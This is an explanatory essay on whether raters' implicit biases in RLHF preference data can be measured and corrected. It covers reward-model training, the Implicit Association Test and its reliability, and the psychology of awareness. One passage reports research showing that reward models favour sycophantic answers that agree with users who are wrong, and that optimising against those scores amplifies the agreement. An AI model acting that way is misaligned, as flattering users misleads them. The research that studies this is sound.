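# Can Implicit Bias in Human Feedback Be Measured and Corrected?

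## Rater labels, reward models and the Implicit Association Test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the kind of answers people preferred when they compared its outputs. These people, called raters, are mostly paid contractors. Their judgements may carry implicit biases, which are leanings (for instance, against a dialect or a group of people) that a rater does not intend and may not notice. Psychologists dispute exactly what "implicit" should mean. Since the 1990s they have tried to measure such leanings in individuals, mainly with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people while they sort words and pictures. Whether anyone can measure and correct implicit bias in human feedback depends partly on how AI companies turn judgements into training data and partly on what the psychologists found.

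### From two answers to a score

Companies say little about how they collect this data. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One of the fuller public accounts is therefore still *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

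OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and picked them with a screening test, partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of roughly 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking contains between six and 36 pairs of answers, and each pair yields a preference label that records which answer the rater judged better, but not why.

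Procedures vary between companies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. They rated their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that the training used only which reply the rater preferred, not how strongly. Human labels are also expensive, and a $500,000 contract counts as a smaller one.

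Next, the company trains a reward model on the labels. This is a language model whose output is a single number, a score r for any answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. It gives A a 50% chance of winning if A and B score the same, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

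Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate unknown scores from known choices. For each label, the computer calculates the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty is 0.13 if the probability is 88%, and 2.13 if it is 12%. The computer then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which generally means raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones. After many thousands of labels, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

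In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values".

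### Why a small lean outlives a large dataset

Raters make ordinary mistakes when they misread, get tired or click the wrong button. These errors don't systematically favor one kind of answer. If raters click the wrong button one time in ten, an answer that should win 80% of its comparisons wins 74%. The scores come out a little too close together, but the better answer still wins most of the time, and two equally good answers still split the labels evenly.

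Systematic error shifts ratings in a consistent direction. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a feature, such as greater length or a more prestigious dialect, that leads raters to score it 0.2 higher. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), so that answer wins about 55% of the time when it should win 50%.

With 100 labels, nobody would notice the lean, because the sampling error (the typical gap between the observed share and the true one due to chance) is about five percentage points, as large as the lean. With 10,000 labels, the sampling error falls to half a percentage point, but the 5-point lean remains. The extra 9,900 labels only give a more precise estimate of what the raters do, including the lean, and a reward model that fits those labels well will learn the 0.2 as if it were quality.

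The lean may also affect only some of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through this case. If 20% of labels come from raters whose chance of choosing one kind of answer has risen by 15 percentage points, the average chance across the dataset rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. A pair that would have split 50/50 then splits 53/47, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12. The paper focuses on raters under psychological strain and has no direct evidence that strain shifts preference labels, but the arithmetic is the same for any cause.

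A large workforce is less reassuring than it sounds if its raters' judgements are correlated. For example, 1,000 raters might be split into groups of 200, with each group sharing a vendor, a schedule and the content they consume. If judgements within a group correlate at 0.1 (an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured the real one), the 1,000 raters provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't increase the average bias, but it makes that bias harder to estimate.

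Training can then amplify a bias that the reward model has learned. In the idealised mathematics, an extra score gap multiplies the odds of producing one answer over the other by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the gap of 0.2 and a hypothetical λ of 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A model that would otherwise have produced the two answers equally often now produces them in a ratio of 88 to 12, compared with the raters' split of 55 to 45.

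Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training weights each answer the starting model might give by an exponential function of its reward score, and a trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average weight than answers without it. They tested the idea on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each question containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the questions where it had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good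 evidence that reward models have biases and that selecting answers by their scores amplifies those biases. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment used finished reward models and did not study the people whose labels trained them.

### The Implicit Association Test, block by block

Some proposals look for the bias in the rater. Appen, a company that sells training data, has a page called *Reduce Your Unconscious Bias* that tells data labelers to learn their own unconscious biases so they don't pass them on, and refers anyone who doubts this to Harvard's online implicit bias tests. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) recommends screening raters in advance and giving more weight to the reliable ones. That study sorted people by rationality, not implicit bias, but its approach is similar in that it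 assesses people before deciding what to do with their labels.

The Harvard tests are Implicit Association Tests (IATs), a method that Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. The method is based on the idea that people sort things faster when two categories that share a key are already linked in their minds. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) reports that visitors to the website of Project Implicit, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had completed more than forty million IATs by late 2023.

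In the version about age, the participant sees one face or word at a time and presses a left or right key to sort it. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, give the standard sequence of seven blocks, 190 trials in all. Applied to age, it might run like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | young faces | old faces |
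| 2 | 20 | good words | bad words |
| 3 | 20 | young faces, good words | old faces, bad words |
| 4 | 40 | young faces, good words | old faces, bad words |
| 5 | 30 | old faces | young faces |
| 6 | 20 | old faces, good words | young faces, bad words |
| 7 | 40 | old faces, good words | young faces, bad words |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice and don't count towards the score. In the other four, faces and words alternate. Participants sort them without ever being asked what they think of old people. If a participant presses the wrong key, the clock usually keeps running until they press the right one, so mistakes lengthen the recorded response time. Researchers typically give half the participants the old-and-good pairing first, because the order can affect the result.

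The result is the D score, which compares speed under the two pairings. Here are some invented times in milliseconds, with four trials per block instead of 20 or 40:

| Block | Pairing | Response times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | young with good | 600, 700, 750, 850 | 725 |
| 6 | old with good | 650, 750, 800, 900 | 775 |
| 4 | young with good | 520, 600, 640, 760 | 630 |
| 7 | old with good | 560, 640, 680, 720 | 650 |

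In blocks 3 and 6, the participant was 50 milliseconds slower on average when old faces shared a key with good words. The standard deviation of all eight times together, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 100 milliseconds. Dividing 50 by 100 gives 0.5. For blocks 4 and 7, the difference is 20 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 80, which gives 0.25. The D score is the average of the two quotients, 0.375. Because it is positive, a researcher would read it as an implicit preference for young people.

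The difference is divided by the spread of the participant's own response times because some people's times vary more than others'. A 50-millisecond gap means more in someone whose times barely vary than in someone whose times vary widely. The division also means that D has no natural translation into behaviour. A score of 0.375 means that the gap was 0.375 times the spread of this participant's response times. It doesn't measure how often they would favour a young job applicant, or an answer in a young person's voice.

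Researchers disagree about whether a score of zero on the test means no preference, as Greenwald and his co-inventors assumed. Critics argued in 2015 that the neutral point for race is about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean that the test labels too many people as biased. Greenwald and colleagues responded with an analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 participants, in which the data fitted a neutral point almost exactly at zero.

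### Reliability and validity

Reliability, a term from testing theory that comes up constantly in arguments about the IAT, is how consistent a measurement is. If a bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms, then 64, then 75 for a person who hasn't moved, it is unreliable. Psychologists check both test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, and internal consistency, which is the agreement between different parts of one sitting, such as two halves of the trials. A test can have high internal consistency but low test-retest reliability if something about the day, such as mood or a recent news story, affects every trial in a sitting and has gone a week later.

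A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, 10,000 labels can consistently show a 5-point lean without being valid. Sorting faces is very different from holding an attitude, as Ratliff and Smith acknowledge, so researchers look for indirect evidence that the IAT is valid. They check whether its scores correlate with other measures of the same attitude, don't correlate with measures of unrelated things, and differ between groups in ways that make sense.

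Predictive validity matters most for anyone hoping to use the test on raters. It is how well a rater's score correlates with the behaviour it is meant to predict, in this case the rater's preference labels. Incremental validity is how much the score improves that prediction when added to a simpler measure, such as a questionnaire.

### The sceptical argument

The IAT has severe critics. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2021) is pessimistic about the validity, reliability and predictive power of indirect measures of attitude, and about whether what they measure causes anything. The psychologists Corneille and Gawronski (2024) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*. Replication Index's *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026) describes IAT scores as having limited validity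 and weak relations with behaviour.

Project Implicit accepts some of these criticisms. Its *About the IAT* concedes that the criticism about predicting behaviour "is accurate", but adds that prediction was never the test's purpose. Its *Ethical Considerations* rules out using the test for diagnosis or selection, including jury selection, because it is not reliable enough. The same page warns that practice alone can change a person's score between sittings, so a lower score after a training course doesn't by itself show that the course reduced bias.

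Carried over to AI, these doubts make up an argument that the whole project is hopeless:

1. Correcting a rater's implicit bias needs a stable score for that rater.
2. The score must predict the rater's labels.
3. There must be an intervention against the bias whose effect lasts.
4. Implicit measures and bias training have failed on all three counts.

Therefore nobody can correct implicit bias in human feedback.

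## What makes a rater's bias implicit

The sceptical argument draws conclusions about implicit bias in raters from implicit measures, such as the IAT, as though "implicit" meant the same thing in both phrases. Psychologists use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that researchers measured a bias from how someone performed on a task instead of asking about it. It can also mean that the person is unaware of the bias, or that they don't intend it and struggle to control it, whether or not they know about it.

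A bias can easily be implicit in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a rater compares two equally good answers about mortgages and prefers the one in standard English to the one in a regional dialect. The rater may not realize that the dialect mattered. Or the rater may feel slightly irritated by the dialect, know that this is unfair, and fail to set it aside. A company could detect either bias indirectly by comparing many labels, but telling the rater about it would be informative only in the first case.

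### From "unconscious" to "indirect"

Greenwald and Banaji borrowed the word "implicit" from memory research in *Implicit Social Cognition* (1995), three years before the IAT appeared. In a typical memory experiment, people who had casually seen a list of words were later more likely to use those words to complete fragments (turning BRA_ _ into "brawn", say), even though they were poor at recalling or recognising the list. Greenwald and Banaji proposed that attitudes and stereotypes could work the same way. They defined an implicit attitude as an "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) trace of past experience" that shapes how someone judges people and things.

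Their case for indirect measures followed from that definition. If people can't find an attitude by looking inward, asking them about it is useless, and a researcher has to infer it from something else they do. But the same article acknowledged in a footnote that "implicit" covered several overlapping distinctions, including unconscious versus conscious, indirect versus direct and automatic versus controlled.

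In *The Implicit Revolution* (2017), the same two psychologists, Greenwald and Banaji, moved to the narrowest of these meanings and strongly endorsed using "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured". They had accepted an argument from memory researchers that every task, direct or indirect, draws on both conscious and unconscious processes. Their example was asking an American student to name the first US president, a direct question to which "George Washington" probably comes to mind with no more effort or insight than "brawn" does. They admitted that they sometimes lapsed into the older usage themselves.

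The 2017 definition is a large concession, because much of the IAT's public appeal came from the idea that it could tell people something they didn't know about themselves. Under that definition, "implicit" describes how a researcher measures a bias, and the person may or may not be aware of it.

### Implicit bias and bias on an implicit measure

In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (2022), Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick proposed keeping the older idea but dropping its connection to the test. They defined implicit bias as an unconscious effect of social category cues on behaviour. These cues are signs of someone's race, gender or other group, and for a rater they could include a dialect. To establish implicit bias, a researcher must show that the cue changed the person's behaviour and that the person was unaware of the effect.

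The definition treats bias as something people do. If we treat it as something inside a rater, our explanations tend to become circular. We explain a low mark by the rater's implicit bias, then cite the same low mark as evidence of that bias.

By this standard, the IAT doesn't measure implicit bias, because most people notice during the test that they are slower and make more mistakes under one of the two pairings. Redefining "implicit" as "indirectly measured" doesn't help much, in Gawronski and colleagues' view, because psychologists have many indirect measures that nobody calls implicit. They reproduced a list of 21 instruments that are called implicit and could find no principle behind the label except that researchers had used it before.

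Other psychologists use "implicit" to mean "automatic", which can mean that a response is unconscious, unintentional, effortless or hard to control. A person can be aware of blushing and still be unable to stop. Similarly, people generally don't intend the bias they show on the IAT and can't easily suppress it, but that doesn't make it unconscious.

*Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) discusses two experiments on racial bias that show why this matters in practice. In one, Payne and colleagues briefly showed participants a Black or a White face, then an object, and asked whether the object was a gun. People mistook harmless objects for guns more often after a Black face. But when they could reconsider without seeing the object again, they corrected almost all of their errors. Apparently they had seen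 the object properly but responded too fast.

Correll and colleagues later used the same correction procedure in a simulated shooting task, with full-length pictures of people in realistic settings. This time a strong racial bias remained after participants had reconsidered. Gawronski and colleagues took this as a sign that race had unconsciously changed what participants thought they saw. That reading is debatable, because in the statistical analysis race affected participants' starting assumptions, not how they took in the evidence. The contrast with the earlier result still applies to rating, where extra time to reconsider should help a rater who reacts too quickly but do little for one to whom an answer in dialect looks less accurate.

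The journal published 11 commentaries on the argument, and nine agreed that implicit bias, if it means unconscious bias, differs from bias on an implicit measure. Several commentators preferred to redefine implicit bias as unintentional bias, which would make the IAT a fair measure of it. Gawronski and colleagues replied that this would leave unconscious bias as neglected as before, and recommended that researchers say "unconscious" or "unintentional" instead of "implicit". Corneille and Béna had already urged this in their commentary, *The "implicit bias" wording is a relic*.

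### Can people report their own bias?

The best-known evidence on awareness comes from Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014). They asked people to predict their results on IATs about five pairs of social groups, then gave them the tests. For each person, the researchers correlated the five predictions with the five scores. According to Gawronski (2019), the median correlation was around 0.65. Participants predicted their results well whether or not they had taken an IAT before, and regardless of how much the researchers told them about the test.

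This correlation tests whether people know the pattern of their scores. Someone who underestimated all five scores by the same amount would still get a correlation of 1. Goedderz (2023) notes that participants did tend to underestimate and mislabel their results. This may be why so many people are surprised by their IAT feedback. They may know that they react worse to one group than to another, but not that Project Implicit would describe the difference as "strong".

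People might also predict the pattern of their scores correctly from general knowledge of which groups their society looks down on. Hahn's team checked this by asking participants to predict other people's scores too, and found that they predicted their own more accurately. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same for gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of the accuracy, but people's own predictions matched their scores better than the predictions of randomly chosen others did.

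The finding has held up, with some qualifications. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* combined 17 exact replications, all run or closely supervised by the original author, and found an average correlation of 0.56 after statistical correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories but only 0.37 online, where much rating takes place.

The most serious counter-evidence is in *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, a set of large experiments in which participants formed new attitudes. On average, participants' predictions of their implicit scores pointed the same way as the attitudes they openly reported, not the scores themselves. The standardised association between predictions and implicit scores was 0.38 among people whose reported and implicit attitudes agreed, and 0.11 among those whose attitudes diverged. So some apparent self-knowledge may come from people reporting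 their ordinary opinions, which happen to match their scores. Perhaps people know their reactions to familiar groups fairly well and to unfamiliar ones poorly, though neither set of studies tested that directly.

There is also a dispute about what kind of awareness this is. *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses the philosopher Jules Holroyd's view that people infer their implicit attitudes from watching their own behaviour and can't inspect them directly. This could be true of Hahn's participants even though they hadn't yet taken the tests, because they had years of reacting to these groups to draw on.

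In further defense of the older view, Ratliff and Smith accept that people aren't completely unaware of their biases, but argue that they may be unaware of them when they aren't paying attention. Krajbich adds that asking people for a prediction may itself draw their attention to the bias. Gawronski and colleagues object that this stretches "unconscious" too far, because by the same logic a person's fondness for their best friend would be unconscious whenever they were thinking about something else.

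That objection is reasonable for psychologists classifying mental states. But a rater working through hundreds of comparisons is unlikely to stop before each one to consider how they feel about the writer's dialect. If the bias operates only when they aren't paying attention to it, it will still affect the labels, and a brief reminder might be enough to reduce it.

Ratliff and Smith also cited their experience of speaking to tens of thousands of people at more than 60 organisations, many of whom were surprised that such cues could affect them. Gawronski answered with a classroom exercise in which students take an IAT about flowers and insects. They are surprised at how hard one of the pairings is, although they already know that they prefer flowers. Both sides admit that their evidence is anecdotal, but the exercise does show that people can be surprised by how they perform on the test without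 being surprised by their attitude.

Corneille and Gawronski argue that self-reports are better instruments than implicit measures. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht endorses their paper in a blog post, *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, and writes that implicit measures "don't work as advertised". Researchers had two main reasons for using a test instead of a question: people might be unable to report a bias, or unwilling to. Hahn's results weaken the first reason. The second has better support, because IAT scores and questionnaire answers agree quite well among people who don't much mind appearing prejudiced, but hardly at all among those who try hard not to appear prejudiced.

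A company might therefore learn as much from an anonymous questionnaire as from an IAT. But if the questionnaire is used to decide who gets hired, applicants have a reason to give the answers they think the company wants. Gawronski and colleagues grant that responses on implicit measures are harder to control, which is an advantage in hiring, but only if the scores predict the labels.

### Knowing a feeling and knowing its effect

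All these studies test whether people know what they feel. Gawronski distinguishes this from knowing where a feeling came from and knowing how it affects one's judgement. Raters mainly need the last kind of knowledge. A rater can notice the dialect, admit that it grates on them, and know which answer they chose, yet sincerely believe they chose it for its accuracy.

There is surprisingly little good evidence on whether people are aware of their implicit biases. In a 2003 study, Gawronski and two colleagues found that people interpreted ambiguous behaviour more negatively when it came from a member of another group, and that the effect was larger in people with higher IAT scores. Trying hard not to be prejudiced made no difference to that link, which suggests that participants didn't realise they were biased. But Gawronski later pointed out that the study's IAT measured reactions to faces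 while its questionnaire asked about cultural differences, so the difference between their results may have come from the topics rather than from awareness.

A hiring experiment by Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) is closer to what raters do. Participants compared a man and a woman applying for a job. When the man had more experience and the woman more education, they tended to choose the man and cite his experience. When the researchers swapped the qualifications, participants still tended to choose the man, but cited his education. Each justification sounds sensible, so the bias is visible only when the two versions are compared. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants believed their justifications or were misleading the researchers.

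### When raters defend the wrong answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people doing a rating task notice when someone swaps their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness." In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and experimenters then secretly handed them the photograph of the other face. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps.

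Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and had each compare 20 pairs of short AI answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer alone and asked the participant to justify choosing it. On four of those ten pages, it was the answer the participant had rejected, shown under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

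Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. Many justified an answer they had rejected. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information". Justifications written after unnoticed swaps did not differ in length or timing from genuine ones.

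The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this wasn't the answer they had chosen, so criticism of the answer's quality didn't count. Some justifications described the answer the participant had originally picked, and others were too vague to trace to either one. By Wu's broader count, 40% of participants showed some awareness, including nine who described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't objected at the time. They may have taken it for a glitch. Wu argues that silent noticing makes no difference because rating platforms record choices, not suspicions. That is true of what a company would see, but noticing matters a good deal to the question of what raters know about themselves.

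The experiment is good evidence that raters' stated reasons don't reliably show why they chose an answer. A company that asks raters to explain their labels will get plausible explanations, but it can't assume that those reasons produced the labels. The experiment doesn't show that the labels themselves were arbitrary, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. Someone can choose for a good reason and then go along with a misleading page.

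The experiment also doesn't show that a social bias drove any of the choices, because Wu didn't vary the dialect, gender or race of anyone in the answers. An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), which Wu cites, comes closer to showing a hidden cause. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason.

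Researchers could run a comparable test on raters by changing only the dialect of an answer, checking whether the labels shifted, and then asking the raters to explain their choices. Even then, raters who didn't mention dialect might know it had influenced them but be too embarrassed to say so. Gawronski and colleagues suggest looking for bias that persists in people who are motivated and able to correct it, reasoning that they would have corrected it if they had known about it.

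### Four raters

The table applies the three meanings to four imaginary raters.

| Rater | Unaware of the effect? | Hard to control? | Can a company measure it indirectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks down a dialect without noticing | Yes | Yes, at least until someone points it out | Yes |
| Marks down a dialect on purpose | No | No | Yes |
| Favours long answers | Perhaps | Probably not, once noticed | Yes |
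| Is tired | Perhaps, even if aware of being tired | Yes | Yes, if it shifts the labels |

The last column barely distinguishes between them. A preference label is an indirect measure of attitudes to dialect, because nobody asks the rater about dialect. So under the 2017 definition, even the rater who penalises a dialect on purpose has an implicit bias once somebody detects it from the labels. This odd result is a good reason not to rely on that definition here.

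The rater who favours long answers falls outside Gawronski and colleagues' definition, since length isn't a social category. This rater may never have noticed the preference, or may think longer answers are more thorough. Either way, the reward model can learn the preference. The tired rater's condition is temporary and has no particular target, so an IAT about any social group would measure the wrong thing.

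### Which proposals need the bias to be unconscious

Appen's advice that data labelers should learn their unconscious biases makes most sense if they don't already know them. A rater who penalises a dialect on purpose already knows about the bias. A rater who knows that the dialect irritates them, but not that this affects their ratings, might benefit, though probably more from seeing their own labels on matched answers than from an IAT score. Gawronski and colleagues expect training that explains implicit bias to be ineffective unless it also gives people practical ways to spot the bias in specific situations and addresses their reluctance to admit it.

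Questionnaires and written justifications work only if raters know what influenced them and are willing to say so. Screening raters with an Implicit Association Test could be worthwhile even if applicants knew their views and merely hid them, provided that the scores were stable and predicted the labels they would give.

Several other proposals don't depend on what the rater knows. A matched-pair test compares labels for answers that differ only in dialect, and it would detect the same bias whether raters were unaware of it, ashamed of it or proud of it. Rewriting every answer in the same dialect before raters see it would remove the cue in all three cases. Adjusting the reward model afterwards requires an estimate of the bias, but not an account of what the rater was thinking. None of these methods requires an IAT score, so the first premise of the sceptical argument, that correction needs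 a stable score for each rater, doesn't apply to them. Awareness does matter if the company wants the raters themselves to change, because an instruction to ignore dialect might help someone who hadn't noticed their bias but would probably do little for someone whose bias was deliberate.

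## Whether an implicit bias score is stable enough to describe one rater

A company that screens raters with an IAT needs the score to mean roughly the same thing next month as it does today. Sceptics assume it won't. Greenwald and Lai (2020) reviewed the most used implicit measures, pooling results from 166 articles. The IAT had an average internal consistency of 0.80 and a test-retest reliability of 0.50. Evaluative priming, an older test that shows people a face or a word and then times how fast they classify the next item as pleasant or unpleasant, did worse, at 0.53 and 0.26. The highest test-retest reliability in the review was 0.56.

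People's stated opinions are steadier than their IAT scores. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which people took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their two IAT scores correlated at 0.44, while their two answers about which race they preferred correlated at 0.88.

### What disappears between sittings

Suppose 100 raters take an IAT and get different scores. With an internal consistency of 0.80, about 20% of the variance in those scores (how much they differ) is noise within the sitting, such as a slow response because someone blinked. The other 80% is consistent across the trials, but only 50% of the total variance carries over to a second sitting. The remaining 30% comes from things like mood, which affect a whole sitting but don't last.

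Even the 50% that lasts may not all be bias. Greenwald and Lai point out that some of it can come from lasting differences between people that are unrelated to the attitude in question.

A correlation of 0.50 is low for screening. If the company turns away the 20 raters with the highest scores and then tests all 100 again, only about nine of those 20 will be in the top 20 the second time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If it chose 20 raters at random, an average of four would be in the top 20.

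### The margin of error around one score

Psychologists convert reliability into a margin of error for one person with the standard error of measurement:

Standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the test-retest reliability. With an illustrative SD of 0.40 and r = 0.50, the standard error is 0.40 × √0.50, or about 0.28. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a rater who scores 0.35 has an interval from about −0.20 to 0.90.

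Project Implicit used to tell visitors that a score of 0.15 meant a slight bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. By those cutoffs, this rater could have anything from a slight preference for old people to a strong preference for young people on the age test.

Comparing two raters is even harder, because both scores contain error. Under the same assumptions, their scores would have to differ by about 0.78 before the company could be confident that the raters really differed. Only about one pair in six would differ by that much.

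Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, got a narrower margin by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of trials at random from those a person had completed, with some trials repeated and others left out, and recalculated the score. They did this 2,000 times for each person. A score that varies widely between redraws depends heavily on a few trials and is less trustworthy. For a score of 0.35 on the race IAT, the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68. For a score of zero, which Project Implicit would once have reported as no bias, it ran from −0.38 to 0.38.

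The bootstrapped interval is narrower because all 2,000 redraws come from the same sitting. If a rater had just read an upsetting news story, it would influence every redraw. As a rough check on this explanation, using the IAT's internal consistency of 0.80 for r in the standard error formula, instead of its test-retest reliability, gives an interval from 0.00 to 0.70, almost the same as the bootstrapped one. So the extra width of the first interval comes mostly from change between sittings.

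Bootstrapping has the advantage of giving each person their own margin of error. The formula assumes that everyone's score is equally precise, which is unlikely when some people respond much more evenly than others. But a company collects labels over weeks or months, so it should care about the wider interval.

Switching to another implicit measure wouldn't help much. Cummins and Hussey compared six of them, using data from thousands of visitors to Project Implicit's website, and found that the IAT was the most precise. The share of people whose scores could be distinguished from neutral was 58 percentage points higher with the IAT than with evaluative priming. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback to make less firm judgements about individuals, which Cummins and Hussey welcomed.

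The test's defenders largely agree. Greenwald and Lai consider reliabilities like these satisfactory for studying correlations across many people, but "problematic" for describing individuals. In their example, an IAT on associations between oneself and death predicted the odds of a suicide attempt over the following six months. They write that a single sitting is still too unreliable to justify using that test to predict whether a particular person is about to attempt suicide.

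### Testing the same rater again

Greenwald and Lai recommend what other fields do with noisy measurements, which is to repeat them and take the average. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of sittings and r is the reliability of one sitting. With four sittings and r = 0.50, the reliability of the average score is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. The formula works because whatever is stable about a rater appears in all four scores, while the errors differ each time and partly cancel. The table applies the formula to a rater whose average score is 0.35, with the same assumptions as before and six minutes per test.

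| Sittings | Reliability of the average | 95% interval | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 to 0.90 | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.04 to 0.74 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.07 to 0.63 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.53 | 54 minutes |

With four sittings, the company could say that this rater's score is probably above zero, but not whether the bias is slight or close to strong. Screening would also improve. Of the 20 highest-scoring raters in 100, about 13 would be in the top 20 again after another four sittings. Evaluative priming is so unreliable in a single sitting that it would need 12 sittings to reach a reliability of 0.80.

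In three studies reported in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023) gave 960 people the same IAT several times, either in one session or over several. About half the variance in scores reflected lasting differences between people, which fits the test-retest figure of 0.50. Averaging several tests roughly doubled the variance that IAT scores shared with people's stated attitudes. They concluded that one IAT is inadequate for estimating a person's lasting bias but that averaging several can give a better estimate. This is the best evidence against the claim that IAT scores are hopelessly unstable, because averaging pure noise would not have strengthened the link with stated attitudes.

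The formula assumes that the errors in different sittings are unrelated, which may not be true if a rater takes all four tests in one afternoon. In the worst case, where whatever causes the missing 30% of the variance stays the same all afternoon, four tests in a row would raise the reliability only to about 0.59. A company would be safer spreading the tests over several days.

### What repeated testing would cost

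The figure of six minutes per test comes from *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians*, in which participants took four different IATs at each assessment. The researchers encouraged them to take breaks between tests to limit fatigue.

Testing each rater four times would take 16 hours in total for a workforce like the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT, and 400 hours for 1,000 raters. At an illustrative $20 an hour, the 400 hours would cost $8,000, which is small next to the $500,000 data contract that Lambert counts among the smaller ones. Each additional topic would cost the same again, because a race IAT score is weak evidence of how a rater reacts to age or dialect.

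The bigger difficulty is turnover. If half of a 1,000-person workforce leaves every six months, the company has to test 1,000 replacements every year, and each needs several days of testing to get a usable score. Someone who stays for two weeks might do much of their labelling before the company has their score, so it would have to delay their work or reconsider their labels afterwards. The scores of new and experienced raters wouldn't be strictly comparable either, given Project Implicit's warning that practice alone can change a score.

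Raters whose jobs depended on the result would also have a reason to cheat. According to Greenwald and Lai, few people work out how to fake an IAT on their own, but most can do it once someone tells them to respond slowly under one of the two pairings. On a large platform, one rater could easily tell the rest. A rater who faked four sittings in the same way would get a very consistent score that had nothing to do with their attitudes.

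### Does the bias belong to the rater or the situation?

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg argued in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) that it is a mistake to treat changes between sittings as error. Their starting point was that group averages are stable even though individuals' scores are not. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* gives the example of a class that takes the IAT at the start and end of a semester. The students' ranking will change, but the class average will hardly move.

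Payne and colleagues explained this by supposing that a test score reflects whatever associations come to mind at that moment, and that these depend strongly on a person's surroundings. People in the same place receive the same cues, so their average score is stable even though individual scores fluctuate. The name alludes to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most individual guesses.

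How a company should respond to a bad score depends on whether the bias comes mainly from the rater or from the situation. Hiring different raters might help if it comes mainly from the rater. But a rater's situation could include the guidelines, the website and the material they have been reading, and if the bias comes mainly from these, the replacements would soon get the same scores.

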